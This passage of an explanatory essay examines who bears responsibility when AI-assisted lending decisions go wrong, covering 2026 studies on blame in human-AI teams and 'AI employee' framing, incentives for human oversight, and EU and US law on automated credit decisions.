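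Buddeberg asks whether anyone should try to build a responsible machine, and thinks the public should debate and decide this before companies do. If Zimmerman is right that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, a fully responsible AI agent would leave the officer and the managers exactly as responsible as before, even though a lender might welcome it as someone else to blame.

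## How people, firms and the law assign responsibility

People who work with AI systems already have to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong, whether or not an AI agent could deserve blame. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In one, people held a loan employee more responsible for a mistake if the employee's partner was an AI system than if it was a colleague. In the other, some managers took less responsibility for a document if they thought an "AI employee" had written it.

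### Blame in a lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case very close to the lending example. An audit finds that a bank's lending team of one employee and one AI model has been rejecting qualified applicants. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, and the vendor says the model only made recommendations.

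In four online studies, participants read about a team that processed loan applications and had made a mistake. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant one particular human member was fully responsible. Some imagined being that member, while others judged a stranger.

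| Study | Participants | The team's mistake | Person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsified financial information | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
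| 3 | 296 | Loans that borrowers couldn't afford | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper's overview gives 65.6 for the falsified information, which would make that difference 14.2, but 64.6 fits its other calculations.)

All the differences are in the same direction. Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that participants blamed themselves more, since people usually try to avoid blame and nothing in the story showed that they were at fault. But participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame for an imaginary mistake, and a real officer who might lose a bonus could react differently.

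Participants in the first study gave themselves more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one, but they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI system, keeping an average of 47.8 points for themselves. Their answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of 33 points compared with 24 for participants with a human colleague. This may be because an even split is an obvious answer for two colleagues but not for a person and a machine.

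Nyilasy and colleagues think the human gets more of the blame because people see the AI system as less free to decide. In the second study, participants also divided autonomy between the two members on a similar scale. The human scored about 70 with an AI partner and 53 with a human colleague. This gap statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference in responsibility. The other studies found no sign that feeling threatened by AI, or beliefs about whether it has a mind, explained the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. A stronger test would be to tell some participants that the AI system had a lot of freedom and others that it had very little.

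The researchers did not register their plans in advance. Their scale also required participants to take a point of responsibility away from one member for each point they gave the other, so participants could not answer that both were fully responsible. They also could not blame the managers who had arranged the work.

### The "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers actual work to check. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organization's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appeared on its staff or workflow charts.

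In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. Everyone got the same documents, but the researchers told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. ALEX-3 and Alex both reported to the manager. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, had registered the trial in January 2026 and planned to measure outcomes including error detection and requests for further review.

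Among the 813 managers analyzed, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome overall, but it did make a difference to those whose employers already had AI agents on their organization charts. The detailed figures come from a March 2026 draft. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July version, gives the same 16% fall in error detection.

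| Managers in organizations with AI agents on their charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors. It fell from 0.44 to 0.37, a drop of 16%.

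The researchers paid managers for requesting another review if they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalized them for requesting one if they had found more, so a manager who had reviewed badly was right to ask. But somebody else would then have had to do the work, so more requests did not necessarily mean extra care. Emma Wiles of Boston University told HRD that the managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road."

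One manager interviewed for the study said that nobody was going to give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but that an error was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something went wrong at another manager's organization, which had an agent called Kevin, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", a gap between whom people see as responsible and whom they can hold responsible.

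These findings come from a fairly small group. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, that is about 190 people, or about 60 per label. The researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the organizations, and the ones with AI agents on their charts tended to be larger, more enthusiastic about AI, and in technology or finance. Size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the results, but something else might. For example, managers who had worked with good agents might have learned that they could check less.

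Besides the name, the descriptions also differed in length of use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may reasonably check a newer tool more carefully. This doesn't affect the comparison between ALEX-3 and the human Alex, who had also been there for six months.

### Why the findings differ

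Wiles and colleagues mainly compare two descriptions of a machine, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare a machine with a person. A loan officer could therefore take more of the blame with an AI partner than with a colleague, and still take less when the lender calls the system an employee rather than a tool.

The human Alex makes a closer comparison possible. Adding the draft's estimated effects to the averages for the tool group gives the approximate share of accountability that managers assigned to themselves:

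| Who drafted the documents | No AI agents on the charts | AI agents on the charts |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 62% | 51% |
| AI employee | 62% | 42% |
| Human employee | 56% | 57% |

In organizations without AI agents on their organization charts, managers kept about 6 points more responsibility for themselves when the employee was an AI than when the employee was human. This gap could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the one Nyilasy and colleagues found. Where AI agents were on the chart, managers kept about 15 points less for themselves with an AI employee. The two studies conflict only for people whose employers already treat AI agents as staff, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not study those people separately. If more firms put agents on their charts, the tendency to blame the human might weaken or reverse. Researchers could test this by giving the loan stories to employees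 of those firms.

Even this comparison is inexact, because Nyilasy and colleagues asked about a partner after a harmful mistake, while Wiles and colleagues asked about a subordinate before the errors had harmed anyone. Managers could also assign accountability to their team or to the organization's leaders. They assigned the team about 12 points more when the subordinate was a human employee than when it was an AI tool, perhaps because they counted the employee as part of the team.

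Feeling responsible after a mistake is also different from looking for mistakes beforehand. The loan officer might sincerely accept blame at the inquiry but still have let the refusals stand during the busiest hours. The loan stories therefore don't show that a lender's officers will check an AI system's work carefully.

### A tool that gets some of the credit

An earlier study suggests that a firm would only partly avoid the problem by calling its systems tools, as critics of the word "teammate" recommend. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 940 people judged a driver who had relied on either an AI assistant or a navigation instrument without AI. Participants firmly described the AI assistant as a tool, yet gave it part of the responsibility for how the drive turned out, which they didn't do with the instrument without AI. Whether the assistant spoke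 or only vibrated made little difference, so a humanlike voice doesn't explain the result.

People gave the AI assistant more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, which fits poorly with the idea that they mention the machine only to excuse the driver. The result also shows how easily people can hold two views at once. Similarly, Wiles and colleagues found that managers who thought they were checking an AI *tool's* work still assigned the tool 14% of the accountability on average.

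Calling the lending system a tool may therefore not be enough to keep responsibility with people. The officer may agree that it is a tool and still think a bad refusal was partly the system's fault. This is true in the sense that the system helped cause the refusal, but the officer would be wrong to conclude that the system will be held partly responsible for it.

### Who answers inside the firm

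Business leaders disagree about who should answer for serious AI errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a Wharton School survey that put the question to more than 1,000 of them. Roughly a quarter chose the employee using the AI, roughly a quarter chose that employee's manager, and roughly a quarter chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

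At the lender, these answers would point to the officer, the reviewing manager, a risk department and the developers. All of them could have done something to prevent the refusals, but if each expects another to take responsibility, a refused applicant may have nobody to talk to.

Many firms seem not to have settled who is responsible for AI. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK by the software company Asana, in which a third had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI. It also cites a 2025 Wharton report, which found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

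Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a named human owner who answers for its mistakes. Her co-author Matthew Kropp, of Boston Consulting Group, explained to Fortune (2026) that "AI doesn't have responsibility." Nobody can hire or fire it. Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) similarly suggests that firms could make managers directly responsible for the errors of their AI subordinates. Wiles and colleagues add that firms need review standards so that people can't simply pass the work on to someone else.

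If the lender named a person as responsible, the shop owner would have someone to call, but this would do less to prevent the next bad refusal unless that person also had some power over the system. Suppose the lender names the loan officer, who can overrule a score but can't retrain the model, see all the refusals or reduce their own workload. The officer would then answer for things that only other people could change. It would be better to name two people, one who answers for individual decisions and has time to make them, and one who answers for the scores and can order tests or withdraw the system.

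The second kind of owner matters more as agents do more by themselves. Entrepreneur describes a US retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the program sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. At more than 50 messages a minute, no owner could have read them all first. The owner could still answer for whether someone had tested the instructions and limited how many messages the program could send before a person checked a sample.

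Another option is to give the AI system a smaller role in the decision. ITPro describes a ten-month trial in which 45 cybersecurity analysts put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4, an older language model. Only 4% of the questions explicitly asked what to do. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data or editing text, and they made the decisions themselves. If the lending system only summarized the file, it would be harder to say that it had made the decision, though a bad summary could still mislead the officer.

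### Why people stop checking

Making someone responsible for an AI system's work doesn't give that person a reason to check every file. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that firms may have to pay more to motivate people to oversee a more reliable system, because it fails rarely and unpredictably.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let e be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, c what it costs the officer in effort to check it, and B a bonus for each error caught. If a check always reveals an error, checking pays for the officer only when

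e × B > c.

The bonus must be more than about 7 times the cost of a check if 15% of recommendations are wrong, and more than 100 times if only 1% are. A sense of duty may lead the officer to check anyway, but a lender that relied on this would need the officer to be more dedicated as checks found fewer errors.

A penalty for missed errors has the further difficulty that someone must discover them. If d is the chance that a missed error comes to light and P is the penalty, checking pays when

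e × d × P > c.

Lenders usually discover a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but they rarely discover a wrongful refusal. Suppose 15% of refusals are wrong and the lender learns of only 2% of those. To make checking a refusal worthwhile, the penalty for a discovered error would have to exceed 333 times the cost of a check. If the lender approved a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it would learn of at least 10% of the wrongful refusals, and a penalty of 67 times the cost would be enough.

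These numbers are made up. It would be unfair to penalize an officer over one borrower who happened to repay, but over many files, a random sample would show whether the officer was letting bad refusals through. Without such a sample, the officer has a reason to worry about bad approvals but very little reason to worry about bad refusals, no matter whom the lender names as responsible.

### Human oversight in EU law

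The law can require some of what firms neglect. If the lender operated in the European Union, its system could fall under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act treats AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Natural persons include a shop owner who borrows in her own name but not a company, so these rules might cover only some of the lender's applicants.

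Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to choose suitable people for this oversight and support them. The table compares the main requirements with the lending example.

| What the Act requires | The lending example |
|---|---|
| The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | The officer didn't know how the system treated seasonal income |
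| The overseer can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The officer let refusals stand despite what applicants had said |
| The overseer can interpret the output correctly | The report didn't show what had lowered the score |
| The overseer can disregard or reverse the output | The officer could change any recommendation |
| The overseer can stop the system | The officer could overrule one result at a time, but had no obvious way to halt the scoring |
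| The overseer has the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The officer had the authority but too little time |

A person made every final decision at the lender, so on paper it had what most people think of as human oversight, but it would have done badly on most of the other requirements.

These duties fall on the developer and the lender, not on the officer personally. A lender that built its own system would have both sets of duties, so it couldn't blame a vendor. A lender that bought the system could complain that the vendor's report hid the reasons for a score, but would still have to explain the crowded working day.

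The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery. A lender in 2026 can therefore use Article 14 as a guide but isn't yet bound by it.

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender has this duty whether or not a person took part in the decision. A rule like this would help the shop owner more directly than a rule about oversight, but only if the lender knew the real reason. An officer who had only a score to go on couldn't provide it.

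### Who pays

Oversight duties alone don't compensate anyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if nobody proves negligence, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

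This would help the family of the child in Matthias's robot dog example. If a court found the dog defective, its maker would have to pay for the injury, even if nobody at the company had been careless. Liability under the directive doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves blame, so the family could receive compensation even if the philosophical argument about a responsibility gap remains unsettled.

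The directive would not help the refused applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under it. A shop owner who paid more interest elsewhere because of a wrongful refusal has suffered a purely financial loss.

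Another proposal that might have helped her was the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

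The shop owner therefore has to rely mainly on national law. She would usually have to prove that the lender was at fault and that this caused her loss, but most of the evidence would be in the lender's files. Lenders are also generally free to turn customers away, as long as they follow rules such as those against discrimination. Having a seasonal business is not a protected characteristic, although she might have a case if the error mostly affected members of a protected group.

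So the law would more readily compensate someone injured by a defective machine than someone rejected for a loan because of a skewed score. Courts often won't require the lender to treat rejected applicants fairly, so the lender will have to choose to do it.

### When a signature is only a formality

EU data protection law already limits what would be a lender's best defense, that a person signed every loan refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

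The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank that relied on it refused her a loan. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Adding a human step at the end doesn't automatically make such a decision lawful, though not every score a loan officer sees is an automated decision.

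The officer in the example seems to have met this standard in quiet hours but not at peak hours, when the officer wasn't really considering what the applicant had said. A court would have to look at how the lender actually made its decisions, because the written procedure wouldn't show this difference.

The number of recommendations that an officer changes is some evidence, but it is easy to misread. In the earlier made-up figures, the officer alone was right in 80% of cases and the system in 85%. At those rates, they must disagree in at least 5% of cases, and in 29% if their errors are independent. If the officer changes almost nothing, the decisions can't all be the officer's own unaided judgments. But the officer may have read the system's reasons and sensibly accepted them. At the firm in Zhejiang, officers and the system agreed on nearly all refusals, but we can't tell from this alone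 whether the officers were careless or the refusals were obvious.

The lender could find out more by using Wiles and colleagues' method. It could plant a mistake in a few reports, such as a debt that the applicant has already repaid, and see whether officers catch it. It would have to correct each report before anyone sent the applicant a decision. If officers caught most of the planted mistakes in the morning and almost none at peak hours, the lender would know when a signature was good evidence that an officer had checked the report.

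Adding more signatures may not help. When another review was free, 98% of the managers in Wiles and colleagues' tool group asked for one. If the lender added a second officer, both might check less, the first because a colleague would look at the file later and the second because a colleague already had. Both officers would have signed, but each could honestly say they had relied on the other.

The lender could also require officers to give a reason for every refusal, not only for changed recommendations, in words the applicant could understand and dispute. Officers might start copying the same sentence into every file, so someone would have to read a sample. The rule would also lengthen officers' already crowded days unless the lender gave them fewer applications. If the lender wouldn't do that, it would be more honest to tell applicants that the system decides at busy times, and to give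 refused applicants an appointment with an officer who has time to reconsider.
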